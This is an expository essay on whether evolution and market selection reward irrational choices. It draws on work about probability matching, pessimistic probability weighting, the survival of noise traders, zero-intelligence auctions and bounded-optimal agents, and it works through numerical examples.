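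Brennan and Lo suggest that such behaviour evolved long ago, because researchers have seen similar anomalies in ants, bees, fish, pigeons and primates. But Feher da Silva and Baldo write that rats, monkeys, pigeons and fish tend to settle on the better option. Both papers cite the same 1961 experiment on fish. If matching is mainly a human habit, it is less likely to have evolved long ago.

Feher da Silva and Baldo propose instead that people match because they are looking for patterns. They tested this idea on simulated animals with very small neural networks. Each animal had to predict the next digit in a repeating string of 0s and 1s, such as 101101101. Two-thirds of the digits were 1s, and the repeating part was between 3 and 729 digits long. The animals that predicted best had the most offspring, and each population evolved for 1,000 generations.

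Animals with larger networks and short strings learned the pattern and were right almost every time. When the string was too long to learn, the animals evolved to always predict 1, which was right about 67% of the time. After the digits were shuffled, animals that had never found a pattern kept predicting 1 and stayed at about 67%. Those that had learned one kept predicting a mix of 0s and 1s, and their accuracy fell to about 56%.

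Finding a pattern raises accuracy by 33 percentage points compared with always predicting 1, while searching for a pattern in a random sequence lowers it by 11. If the stakes are equal and the search always succeeds when there is a pattern, searching is the better strategy when more than a quarter of sequences have one. The matching itself brings no benefit. *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?* (Houston, McNamara and Steer, 2007) discusses this type of explanation, in which a bad choice is a side effect of a rule that performs well overall.

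The simulation shows that such a side effect is possible, but not that it is unavoidable. Each population evolved with only one repeating string and met random sequences only after evolution had stopped. Selection therefore could not favour animals that gave up when there was no pattern. Feher da Silva and Baldo point out that giving up is difficult, because an animal may mistake a long pattern for randomness.

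### Preferences that go in circles

Natural selection can also favour choices that seem contradictory but, unlike matching, are predictable. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014) showed this in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* by modelling an animal that gets food as fast as possible. In their model, an option may disappear soon, or a better one may return. For some parameter values, the animal should choose B over A, C over B and A over C, which violates transitivity.

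A simplified example shows how this can happen. An animal has ten minutes to feed. Each food disappears after a certain time unless the animal has started eating it.

| Food | Energy | Minutes to eat | Disappears after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 6 | 3 minutes |
| B | 2 | 2 | 5 minutes |
| C | 4 | 4 | 1 minute |

- Offered A and B, the animal should start with B, because A will still be there two minutes later. It gets 7 units of energy. If it starts with A, B disappears and it gets 5.
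- Offered B and C, it should start with C and then eat B, for a total of 6. If it starts with B, it loses C and gets 2.
- Offered A and C, it can eat only one of them, so it should choose A.

The same animal also violates independence from irrelevant alternatives, because adding option A reverses its choice between B and C. When only B and C are available, it starts with C. When A is also available, its best plan is to eat B and then A, so it starts with B.

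The contradiction disappears if the options are whole meals instead of first bites. "B then A" is worth 7, "C then B" 6, "A alone" 5, "C alone" 4 and "B alone" 2, and the animal always picks the most valuable meal available. The economist Herbert Gintis made this objection in Nature News' *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014). He praised the paper but found its results unsurprising because there are really more than three options. The behavioural ecologist Tanya Latty added that animals rarely meet all their options at once in the wild. An experiment offering two foods side by side may therefore trigger a rule that evolved for deciding whether to eat something or keep looking.

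Circular preferences seem to be uncommon in practice. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* cites an analysis that found relatively few violations of transitivity in human and animal data. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports one in a roundworm, which preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. The researchers found this cycle after adjusting the doses, and it doesn't show that circular preferences help worms survive. Fruit flies choose mates consistently, which suggests that selection can also favour transitivity.

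### Expecting the worst

Shared risk may also explain some biased beliefs. Suppose a lineage can have 1.8 offspring per animal every year, or an even chance each year of one or three per animal. The second option averages 2, but its geometric mean is √(1 × 3) = 1.73. An animal that compares averages will pick the gamble, and its lineage will grow more slowly.

If the animal instead treats the 50% chance of three offspring as a 36.6% chance, it values the gamble at 0.366 × 3 + 0.634 × 1 = 1.73 and correctly turns it down. Giving good outcomes less weight than their probability is called pessimistic probability weighting. Price and Jones (2020) argue in *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* that natural selection should produce this weighting.

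The argument is mathematical and doesn't rely on simulations. Small fluctuations lower the logarithm of long-run growth by roughly the variance divided by twice the square of the mean. An animal that considers only average fertility or survival therefore overrates every uncertain option, and pessimism corrects the error. With this correction, preferences remain transitive but violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's condition about mixing gambles.

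However, an animal could make the right choice with accurate probabilities if its utility were the logarithm of its number of offspring. The gamble would then be worth ½ ln 3 + ½ ln 1 ≈ 0.55, less than the steady option's ln 1.8 ≈ 0.59. Price and Jones rule this out by assuming that utilities can reflect fertility and survival but cannot adjust for fluctuations over time. The assumption has some basis, because an animal can learn what feeds it within its lifetime but cannot observe how its lineage fares over centuries. Even so, the case for pessimism depends on this assumption as well as on selection.

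The evidence from people is also mixed. In experiments, people often show optimism by giving too much weight to small chances of a good outcome. Price and Jones reply that it is hard in these experiments to separate beliefs about probability from attitudes to the outcomes.

Their main example is herding in northern Kenya. Goat herds grow three times as fast as camel herds, yet many households keep both and add more camels as they become richer. A household with only goats has a 0.4% chance of surviving long term, compared with nearly 70% for one with a mixed herd of mostly camels. These herders may be maximising quite accurately, because even someone who doesn't distort probabilities has good reason to keep camels if they want the household to survive.

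### A winner that only looks reckless

In *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making*, Wu and Pulcu (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. Their simulated agents chose between pairs of gambles with prizes of 10 to 100 points. An agent valued a gamble by raising the prize to a power *ρ* and multiplying the result by a possibly distorted probability. If *ρ* is above 1, large prizes count for disproportionately more, which by itself makes an agent seek risk. Agents were more likely to pick the gamble they valued more when the difference in value was larger.

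Wu and Pulcu first let 15 strategies compete in a population of 45,000. They used 10,000 environments, each with 100 generations and one pair of gambles per generation. Risk-seekers with accurate probabilities did best when choices were very noisy, and risk-neutral agents did best when choices were more reliable. The researchers then put 1,000 random strategies into each environment. Most winners had a *ρ* above 1, and the strategy that won a final contest among the winners had a *ρ* of 1.88.

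The champion also underrated probabilities, however, which nearly cancelled out the risk-seeking effect of its high *ρ*. It was therefore hardly a risk-seeker, and it ranked gambles almost exactly by expected reward. For example, a 30% chance of 100 points has an expected reward of 30 points, and an 80% chance of 40 has one of 32. An agent with a *ρ* of 1.88 and accurate probabilities would choose the first gamble. The champion treated 30% as about 11% and 80% as about 67%, so it valued the gambles at roughly 609 and 685 and preferred the second.

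The champion did better because it made fewer mistakes. Its formula increases the difference between these gambles from 2 points to about 77. At a noise level where a risk-neutral agent would choose the better gamble 60% of the time, an agent with the champion's values would choose it almost every time. Wu and Pulcu also attribute the champion's success to following differences in expected value more precisely. A risk-neutral agent that never chose by mistake would do at least as well.

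The simulation also tied reproduction to each strategy's expected reward, so an unlucky gamble could never wipe out a lineage, even though that danger is what makes hedging useful. Wu and Pulcu suggest that more competition favours more risk-taking, but the trend across their eight population settings was not statistically significant (*r* = 0.346, *p* = 0.40).

The argument for taking risks is better when the benefit of food rises steeply. A bird that needs ten units of food to raise a chick should prefer an even chance of 4 or 12 units to a certain 8, which would leave it with no chick. A perfectly rational bird whose utility is the number of its chicks would take the same risk. *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations* (Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen, 2019) reports simulations in which risk-prone strategies evolved when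 individuals' outcomes were less closely correlated.

### What the lineage maximises

Matching in the nesting example can be defended as rational because it maximises the long-run growth of the lineage. An individual can also have good reason to follow the rule if it cares about its share of the next generation rather than its number of offspring. That share, or relative success, is the animal's number of offspring divided by the lineage's average in the same year. When 75% of the lineage nests in the valley, a valley nest has an expected relative success of 0.75 × 3/2.25 = 1, and a plateau nest has 0.25 × 3/0.75 = 1. Neither choice is better, so a weighted coin toss is rational. If 90% nested in the valley, the figures would be 0.83 and 2.5, and an animal would do better on the plateau. The 75% mixture is therefore a Nash equilibrium, as it is for the commuters who choose roads at random.

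This reply shows that matching in a shared environment is not irrational, but it does not change the result about selection. Animals that maximise their own expected number of offspring still lose to animals that don't, because the expected number of offspring is the wrong quantity to maximise. Investors face a similar choice between average and long-run growth, though survival in a market also depends on other things.

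The reply is even stronger for the circular food choices, because the animal has one consistent aim and its choices look contradictory because its options are described too crudely. There is a wider dispute about whether every successful rule can be redescribed in this way.

Pessimistic weighting is harder to explain away, because the animal's beliefs are wrong by assumption. These false beliefs help because its goal is also wrong and the two errors offset each other, much as the distortions did in Wu and Pulcu's champion. Correcting only the beliefs would therefore make the animal worse off, though correcting the goal as well would leave it no worse off than before.

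Matching is still a mistake for Feher da Silva and Baldo's simulated animals by any of these measures. It lowers their accuracy on random sequences and doesn't protect their lineage from anything. Selection favoured the ability to learn patterns, but an animal that could also tell when there was no pattern would be right almost every time on the repeating strings and 67% of the time on the shuffled ones.

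## Do markets drive out traders who make mistakes?

Success in a market has a similar effect to reproduction. Traders who make money have more to invest next time, and those who lose it all have to stop. In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman argued that this "natural selection" helps to justify assuming that firms maximise profits, because the assumption sums up what a firm must do to survive. Other economists extended the argument to investors. If they are right, biased beliefs that might help an animal's lineage would ruin a trader, and prices would eventually be the same as if everyone were rational.

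Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, had made the weaker claim that a firm stays in business by making a profit, which only requires doing better than its actual competitors. "Even in a world of stupid men there would still be profits," he wrote. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still driving, and an observer might credit them with foresight they never had. Survival is therefore poor evidence of good reasoning, and competition can't favour the best rule if nobody uses it.

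### Two bettors

Suppose Ann and Bob bet repeatedly on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. In each round they stake all their money, then split the pot in proportion to how much each bet on the winning side. Ann knows the odds and puts 60% of her money on heads and 40% on tails. Bob thinks the coin is fair and puts 50% on each side.

If both start with $50, there is $55 on heads and $45 on tails. After heads, Ann has 30/55 of the $100 pot, or $54.55, and Bob has $45.45. After tails, Ann has $44.44 and Bob has $55.56. Heads therefore multiplies Bob's wealth relative to Ann's by 0.5/0.6 = 0.83, and tails multiplies it by 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. Because wealth multiplies as populations do, the logarithm again shows the long-run trend. The expected change in the logarithm of Bob's relative wealth is 0.6 ln 0.83 + 0.4 ln 1.25, or about −0.02 a round. Over many rounds, his relative wealth shrinks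 by about 2% a round on average and halves in about 34 rounds.

As Ann gets richer, the share of the pot on heads rises from 55% towards the true 60%. The main argument for market selection is that accurate traders gain both wealth and influence over prices in this way.

The process is slow, however. After 34 rounds, Bob is still the richer of the two about one time in four. If he believed the chance of heads was 58%, his relative wealth would take about 840 rounds to halve, or 70 years at one bet a month.

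### Knowing the odds and losing anyway

Betting in proportion to the true probabilities, as Ann does, is an example of the Kelly rule, which makes a bettor's wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) reports Blume and Easley's 1992 result that a trader whose rule always gives the highest expected growth in her share of wealth ends up with all the wealth. But a trader can have correct beliefs without following such a rule.

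Ann may save too little. If she spends 5% of her money after each round and Bob spends 2%, his wealth grows by about 1.1% a round relative to hers, and he eventually owns almost everything. Her spending need not be a mistake, since she may prefer to enjoy her money sooner.

A trader who knows the true odds may also bet in a way that suits her goals but leads to ruin. Suppose people who think a coin is fair hold nearly all the money, so a winning bet on either side doubles the stake. Carol knows the true odds, which favor heads, and wants the highest expected wealth, so she bets everything on heads every round. Like a lineage that always nests in the valley, she does best on average but loses everything the first time the coin lands tails. Bob, who is wrong about the coin, outlasts her by putting half his money on each side.

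Firms face a similar danger. Blume and Easley describe a model by Dutta and Radner (1999) in which a firm that maximises the expected value of its dividends keeps only limited reserves, so a run of losses eventually bankrupts it. A firm that pays its owners less can be more likely to survive.

### When the argument works

In 2000, Alvaro Sandroni reached a conclusion much closer to Friedman's, which Blume and Easley generalised in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006). In their models, traders dislike risk and choose how much to save as well as what to buy. Markets are complete, meaning people can trade claims on every possible event. If everyone is equally patient and some traders have correct beliefs, traders whose beliefs stay wrong lose everything in the long run, regardless of how strongly any trader dislikes risk.

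The coin example shows why. Bob is sure that heads will come up half the time in the long run. He therefore sells Ann his claims on futures in which it comes up 60% of the time, which he thinks will never happen, and buys her claims on futures in which it comes up 50% of the time. When heads does come up 60% of the time, Bob has already sold his claims on that future.

Bob can still outlast Ann if he is sufficiently more patient than she is. Economists measure patience with a discount factor, the weight a person gives to consumption in the next period relative to consumption now. Bob's mistaken belief puts him at a disadvantage of about 2% a round, so his discount factor has to be more than about 2% higher than Ann's to make up for it.

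Blume and Easley also compared traders who learn. Bayesians who initially consider the truth possible do better than comparable traders who don't use Bayes's rule. Among these Bayesians, those with fewer unknown quantities to estimate do better. Similarly, estimating two averages instead of one caused larger errors in the café owner's problem, but in the market, the traders with more to estimate never recover the money they lose while learning.

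These results depend on complete markets and on total resources that stay within fixed bounds. Real markets are incomplete, if only because few people can sell a claim on their future wages. In Blume and Easley's examples of incomplete markets, optimists can push up the price of an asset so far that rational traders respond by consuming more now and saving less. They are then driven out because they have saved too little. Coury and a co-author found that incomplete markets favour a range of beliefs, some of which never converge on the truth, however patient the traders are.

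Even where selection works, the people it eliminates end up with nothing. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) argues that restrictions on trade can therefore be worthwhile when people hold different beliefs. A borrowing limit, for example, might stop Bob from betting away his future income.

### Getting rich by underrating risk

A trader can also gain from a mistake that leads her to take more risk. In *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets*, De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1991) studied "noise traders" who misjudge how much returns vary. They found that these traders can earn higher expected returns than rational investors with similar attitudes to risk, and are almost certain to end up with a large share of total wealth.

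Suppose a stock returns 6% a year more than a safe asset on average, with a variance of 0.04 (a standard deviation of 20%). In a standard model, the share of her wealth that a rational investor puts into the stock is the extra return divided by the product of the variance and her risk aversion. With a risk aversion of 3, the rational share is 0.06/(3 × 0.04) = 50%. If she puts a share *w* into the stock, her wealth's long-run growth rate exceeds the safe rate by roughly 0.06*w* − 0.02*w*².

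| Variance the investor believes in | Share in the stock | Long-run growth above the safe rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 (correct) | 50% | 2.5% a year |
| 0.02 | 100% | 4% a year |
| 0.01 | 200%, with borrowed money | 4% a year |
| 0.005 | 400%, with borrowed money | −8% a year |

The rational investor gives up some growth for safety, while moderate overconfidence moves an investor closer to the growth-maximising share of wealth in the stock (150%). But for someone with a risk aversion of 3, putting everything into this stock is no better than putting everything into the safe asset. The error is therefore adaptive when measured by wealth, even though it makes the investor worse off by their own preferences.

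The result also assumes that noise traders don't affect prices. Blume and Easley object that traders who came to dominate a market would have to affect prices. As overconfident investors grew richer, they would bid up the stock and reduce its future returns, and rational investors might profit from the mispricing.

Taking advantage of it can be risky, though. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1989) presents an earlier model in which noise traders move prices unpredictably. Suppose a share is worth $100 and optimists have driven it up to $120. A rational trader can borrow a share, sell it and hope to buy it back for $100. If the optimists first push the price to $150, she is $30 down and may run out of money before the price falls. This danger discourages rational traders from betting heavily against the noise traders, who can earn higher expected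 returns because they bear the risk they create. Higher expected returns do not guarantee survival, however, as Carol's bets on heads show.

*The roots of rationality*, by Bhui, Dorst and colleagues, points out that rational traders may even buy an overpriced asset in the hope of selling it before the price falls, which can create a bubble. Rational people correct others' mistakes when they gain by doing the opposite of what others do, as at the El Farol bar, and amplify them when they gain by doing the same.

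### Little money, large influence

Friedman's argument assumes that traders who lose their money also lose their influence. Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2004) showed in *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* that this need not be true. In their simplest example, a stock pays a single dividend between 0 and 1, with higher dividends more likely. A bond that is certain to pay 1 has a price of 1. If all traders are rational and have logarithmic utility, the stock costs 0.50.

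Another trader then buys 99% of what the stock pays if the dividend is below 0.01, and a payment of about 0.01 otherwise. The probability of a dividend that low is 1 in 10,000. According to Kogan and colleagues' formulas, this purchase takes only about 3% of the market's wealth, yet the stock's price falls to about 0.25. Everyone else would now have almost nothing if the dividend were tiny, so they would pay a lot in advance for money they would receive in that event. The bond would still pay in full and the stock would pay hardly anything, so the stock loses half its value relative to the bond.

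In a multi-period model, a permanent pessimist with logarithmic utility always loses out to a rational trader in the long run, but his influence on prices fades more slowly than his wealth. In a 50-period example, his share of wealth on the most likely path falls from half to about 1% by period 25. The stock's calculated price at that point is still 8.5% lower than it would be without him.

When both traders dislike risk more than this, a moderate optimist drives out the rational trader, while pessimists and extreme optimists still vanish. As in the table above, the rational trader is too cautious for their wealth to grow fastest, and optimism offsets the same caution in the optimist. Even a very large error can count as moderate. With the risk aversion and volatility used in one example, an optimist could overestimate growth by up to 26 percentage points per period and still win.

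Unlike De Long and colleagues' overconfident investors, this optimist affects prices. But nobody in the model consumes anything until the end, and total resources have no upper limit. Kogan and colleagues later proved that markets do drive out traders with mistaken beliefs if either total resources or traders' relative risk aversion stays within bounds. Relative risk aversion is constant, and therefore bounded, in the 2004 model, so the optimist's success there presumably depends on nobody consuming earlier. The later paper still treats influence on prices separately from survival, because influence depends on how much traders' shares of consumption fluctuate, not on how large those shares are.

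### Traders with no intelligence

A market might also allocate goods efficiently even if none of its traders makes good decisions. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced people with programs that made random bids and offers in a double auction, where buyers and sellers can name prices at any time. The only restriction was that the programs could not trade at a loss. Allocative efficiency, the traders' total gain as a share of the largest possible gain, was close to 100%. Gode and Sunder concluded that this efficiency comes largely from the structure of the auction and does not require intelligence or even a desire for profit. Gode, Spear and Sunder (2004), in *Convergence of Double Auctions to Pareto Optimal Allocations in the Edgeworth Box*, extended the result to an economy with two goods.

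A small example suggests that a ban on trading at a loss accounts for much of the market's efficiency. One buyer values an item at $10 and another at $6, while one seller has a cost of $3 and another of $7. The largest possible gain is $7, when the $10 buyer trades with the $3 seller and the others don't trade. If the $10 buyer trades with the $7 seller instead, the $6 buyer can still trade with the $3 seller, and the total gain is $6. So as long as people keep trading until no profitable trade is left, the ban guarantees that this market achieves at least 6/7, or about 86%, of the largest possible gain.

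In *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, Gjerstad and Shachat argue that the ban on trading at a loss is a rule about the traders' behaviour and not part of the market. An auctioneer can stop people from bidding money they don't have, but can't stop them from bidding more than an item is worth to them, because the auctioneer doesn't know that value. Traders who never accept a loss already meet a minimal standard of rationality, and the trading programs that were free to make losses did not reach efficient outcomes.

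Random traders also set prices badly, with far more variation than human traders. In Gjerstad and Shachat's comparison, the typical standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for the restricted random programs, 1.70 for people, and 1.74 for programs that learned in a simple way which offers others would accept.

Cliff and Bruten showed in *Zero is Not Enough* that even the average price can be wrong when supply and demand are asymmetric. Suppose many sellers each have one item that cost them $50, and a few buyers each value an item at $100. Competition between intelligent sellers should push the price down to about $50. Random traders will deal at any price from $50 to $100, so their average price is higher.

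*Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* reports that avoiding losses is not enough for high efficiency if traders can't keep drawing new random offers, and that learning then improves efficiency sharply. But in the simulations in *Trading Restrictions, Price Dynamics and Allocative Efficiency*, smarter traders made prices less stable and reduced efficiency.

An individual trader can easily improve on random bidding. In *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, Wright and Wellman used reinforcement learning to find more profitable strategies in markets of zero-intelligence traders. Gode and Sunder's programs therefore show that a group can do well with very simple rules, but not that those rules would survive competition.

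### When accurate forecasts cost money

In most of these models, accurate forecasts are free. In 1997 William Brock and Cars Hommes modeled producers who can either pay for a perfect forecast of the next price or assume, for free, that it will equal the last one. Producers tend to switch to whichever method has recently earned more after costs.

Suppose the producers are farmers whose planting responds strongly to the price they expect. If they all expect a price $1 above equilibrium, they grow so much that the price ends up $2 below equilibrium. A farmer whose forecast is wrong by *e* dollars loses *e*² dollars of profit, and a perfect forecast costs $5 a season.

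If the last price was 10 cents too high and every farmer always uses the latest price as a forecast, the next four prices are 20 cents too low, 40 cents too high, 80 cents too low and $1.60 too high. The forecasts are wrong by $0.30, $0.60, $1.20 and $2.40, which costs each farmer $0.09, $0.36, $1.44 and $5.76. Farmers who pay for forecasts earn less than those who don't until the fourth season. Then they earn more, and other farmers start to pay.

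If 95% of farmers buy the forecast, the next price is only about 6 cents below equilibrium. The last price is then an almost perfect forecast, so farmers stop paying $5 for a slightly better one. Once most of them have gone back to using the last price, which is free, the errors start growing again. In this example, prices swing more and more widely when fewer than a quarter of farmers buy the forecast, and settle down when more do.

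Neither method drives out the other, because widespread use of either one creates the conditions in which the other does better. Brock and Hommes proved that market prices can become chaotic if producers switch readily enough between methods. This result depends on producers having to pay for the perfect forecast. If it were free, they would have no reason to give it up, and market prices would settle at equilibrium.

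Traders in financial markets can find it hard to profit from information for a similar reason. If prices fully reveal what informed traders know, everyone else can learn it without paying. Blume and Easley describe a model by Sciubba (2005) in which informed traders pay for their information, prices reveal only part of it, and uninformed traders survive.

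## If an imperfect rule wins, was it really irrational?

In Brock and Hommes's market, farmers who forecast with last season's price can earn more than farmers who pay for a perfect forecast. Few economists would call the first group irrational, because paying $5 for a forecast that prevents a 36-cent loss would leave them worse off. The same reasoning applies to almost every success of an imperfect rule. A perfectly rational agent who knew that the rule did better would adopt it, so the rule's success isn't evidence against rationality. The economist Kenneth Arrow took this view, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as writing that boundedly rational procedures are "fully optimal procedures" once one accounts for the resources that computation uses.

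This defence can justify any behaviour, because someone can always invent a goal, a belief or a saving of mental effort that makes the behaviour the best choice. For example, a man who bets on a horse because he likes its name may be saving himself the effort of studying the runners. The defence therefore means little unless we settle the agent's goals, its beliefs and how much effort thinking takes before we look at what it does. It also assumes that the agent could discover that the rule is better, could follow it, and would want the results.

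### Counting the cost of thinking

A perfectly rational chess player doesn't need rules of thumb, because she has unlimited computation and can find the best move at once. Defending a rule of thumb as rational therefore requires a different standard. In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good proposed "type II" rationality, which means maximising expected utility after deducting for the time and effort of deliberation.

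Suppose that comparing every phone contract would save a customer €30 more than taking the first acceptable one, but would take three hours that she values at €15 each. She should take the first acceptable contract. But to know that, she needs the €30 estimate, which also takes time to make. Whether to spend ten minutes on it depends on how much it would improve her decision, and working that out takes time too. Savage, who gave the example of betting on a digit of π, suspected that any attempt to include the time and effort of thinking in the theory would end in paradox, though he couldn't prove it.

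Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, looked for a way out of this regress. They describe an agent by a function *f* that gives its action after everything it has perceived so far. *V*(*f*, **E**) is the expected utility of what then happens, averaged over a set of possible environments **E**. A perfectly rational agent has the best of all conceivable functions:

*f*<sub>opt</sub> = argmax *V*(*f*, **E**), over all *f*

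Usually no program can produce this function, because the world doesn't wait while the program computes. A chess program that searches every line to the end would find the right move but lose on time. Russell and Subramanian therefore compare only programs that a given machine *M* can run. If *L<sub>M</sub>* is the set of those programs, a bounded-optimal agent runs

*l*<sub>opt</sub> = argmax *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**), over all *l* in *L<sub>M</sub>*

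In one example, a machine, which could be a mail sorter that has to route each letter before the next one arrives, has three rules. Rules 1, 2 and 3 take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. A deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment within ten seconds, and the machine then acts on the best answer it has finished. Rule 3 finishes before the deadline 30% of the time, so running rule 3 alone is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on average. The same calculation gives the value of other programs, including on a machine twice as fast.

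| Program | Value on the original machine | Value on a machine twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 only | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Rule 2 only | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Rule 3 only | 0.21 | 0.455 |
| Rules 1, 2 and 3 in turn | 0.25 | 0.435 |

No program made from these rules does better than rule 2 alone on the slower machine, or than rule 3 alone on the faster one. So a cruder rule that is wrong for a fast machine can be right for a slow one.

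On Russell and Subramanian's reading, an agent of Good's type would choose the best rule for each letter. It would have to work out whether the letter was easy enough for rule 1, and the deadline might arrive before it finished. A bounded-optimal agent doesn't have to justify each choice, because its designer has compared whole programs in advance. The program may include a quick check for easy letters if the check improves results over all the letters. The two standards coincide only when a designer builds an agent for one decision in one situation.

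This ends the regress for the agent, but leaves the designer with an enormous search. The number of different programs that could fit in 8 megabytes of memory has about 20 million digits, and Russell and Subramanian had not identified the best one for chess. They also proposed a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it would do at least as well as any rival on the original machine in hard enough environments.

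### People who don't do the sum

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, applied bounded optimality to human psychology. For a given brain and environment, they define the best mental shortcut as the one that maximises

E[*u*(result)] − E[cost]

where *u* is utility and the cost is what the same time and mental effort could have achieved elsewhere. The formula resembles Good's, but Lieder and Griffiths don't expect anyone to solve it before acting. They think that evolution and learning have already found good shortcuts for most decisions. Since evolution and learning work with limited information too, people may need "heuristics for choosing heuristics" and will not always choose well.

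The approach can explain several apparent errors. Lieder and Griffiths cite work by Caplin and colleagues showing that Simon's satisficing is optimal in some problems where gathering information uses resources, provided the aspiration level adapts. They also describe a model in which people have limited attention and divide it as well as they can. In that model, adding an option can make someone more likely to choose one of the existing options, which would not happen if their preferences were perfectly consistent.

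*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes resource-rational analysis as putting the cost of cognitive resources into the agent's utility function. A researcher could therefore make a behaviour look rational by assuming whatever cost would justify it. Lieder and Griffiths's method allows researchers to revise the assumed costs when people don't behave as predicted, so a good fit after several revisions is weak evidence that people are using their cognitive resources well.

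People's decisions can still fall short of the optimum under this method. In some experiments, people judge whether more dots are moving left or right and try to earn as many points per second as possible. Researchers can calculate how much evidence a person should collect before answering, allowing for the time that deliberation takes. Holmes and Cohen found that people collect more than that amount.

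### When the agent's model is wrong

Suppose a coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, but a forecaster is certain that the tosses are independent, with a fixed chance of heads. After 1,000 tosses, she is confident that this chance is about one half, and she expects to be right half the time whatever she guesses. A child who always guesses the opposite of the last toss is right every time. The forecaster applied Bayes's rule correctly, but she gave the alternating pattern a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise.

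She would adopt the child's rule if she knew it was better, but she can't learn that without giving up her model, because under that model the child has just been very lucky. Horvitz noted in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (1988) that the axioms of rational choice don't specify how to build a model.

Whether her defeat counts against perfect rationality depends on what "given the evidence" requires. If it requires taking reasonable patterns seriously, she wasn't perfectly rational, and the objection stands. If it requires only consistent beliefs and correct updating, she was perfectly rational and still lost to a child. An agent with unlimited computation could give some probability to every pattern it could describe. Real agents have to leave most patterns out, so a crude rule can help protect them from a bad model.

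### When others respond to the kind of agent it is

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to choose. In the ultimatum game, for example, Eve proposes how to split €10 with Dan, in whole euros, and if he refuses, neither gets anything. If she knows he will always do whatever pays him best at that moment, she offers €1 and he takes it, but if she knows he refuses anything below €4, she offers €4.

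A perfectly rational Dan would therefore want to be someone who refuses low offers. He could sign a contract to pay a friend €10 if he ever accepts less than €4. Refusing €1 would then be his best choice, so he would still be rational. He could instead have a bad temper that Eve can see. He would usually get €4 that way, but if she offered €1 anyway, he would refuse it and gain nothing.

The objection shows that it could be rational for Dan to acquire the temper. It doesn't make the refusal rational, because he could still have accepted and received more money. Without a contract or a temper, he ends up with €1 because Eve knows that he will choose rationally. This is an exception to the idea that perfectly rational agents never do worse for being rational.

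The advantage has limits, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people often refuse offers of 30% or less even when they are anonymous. In a single anonymous game, Eve can't know Dan's character, so refusing only loses him money. If Eve is equally stubborn about offering €1, they both get nothing.

A limited memory can also work as a commitment. If two perfectly rational and selfish players know that they will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly 100 times, both defect in the last round because there is no later round in which to punish them. Nothing they do in round 99 can change that, so they defect in round 99 too, and so on back to the first round. Russell and Subramanian describe a theorem by Abraham Neyman which shows that a largely cooperative equilibrium exists if the players are simple machines whose number of internal states is less than exponential in the number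 of rounds. A machine with too few states to count to 100 can't single out the last round to defect in, though the theorem also covers some machines that can count that far.

Bounded optimality handles such cases better than perfect rationality does, because it is a standard for programs rather than individual actions. If Eve responds to Dan's program, his best program may be one that sometimes refuses money. However, Russell and Subramanian's formal environments respond only to an agent's actions, so they would have to be extended to include someone who can see what kind of program the agent is running.

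### When only the group gains

A selfish agent has no reason to adopt a rule that helps only others, even if she knows exactly how much good it does. Two suspects may agree that silence would be best for the pair, but each would still shorten his own sentence by confessing. The objection works if we suppose that the suspects care equally about both sentences, but then they have different goals, and their silence is generous rather than irrational.

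Boschetti, in *Rationality, complexity and self-organisation*, tries to justify cooperation without changing the agents' goals. In his version of the dilemma, two agents agree to swap objects by post, and either can cheat by sending an empty box. Boschetti argues that because their situations are identical, each should expect the other to reach the same conclusion. An agent who cheated would then be betting that the other had made a mistake.

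This argument is convincing for two copies of the same program, which will make the same choice if they receive the same information. It is much weaker for two strangers, who may not reason alike even when they are in the same position. If one has already sent the object, the other still gains more by cheating.

Boschetti draws a more general conclusion from comparing several games. In the minority game, agents who try to outsmart one another can do better than agents who toss a coin, which is the strategy that symmetry suggests. Savit and colleagues' agents did so with a memory of six rounds. When a resource is slightly more plentiful, the best rule is for each agent to consider how much the group's total would fall if that agent were absent. Suppose two bays can each supply 50 fish a day and nine boats can each catch up to 10. If six boats are in one bay and three in the other, the total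 catch is 50 + 30 = 80. Any one of the six boats adds nothing, because the other five could catch all 50 fish. If one of them moves to the quieter bay, it adds 10 and the total rises to 90.

Boschetti infers that no single definition of rational behaviour fits every problem. Fixing a definition in advance may lead to paradoxes like the prisoner's dilemma, while analysing each problem before defining rationality takes a lot of work. He favours borrowing a definition that has worked in similar problems and revising it when it fails.

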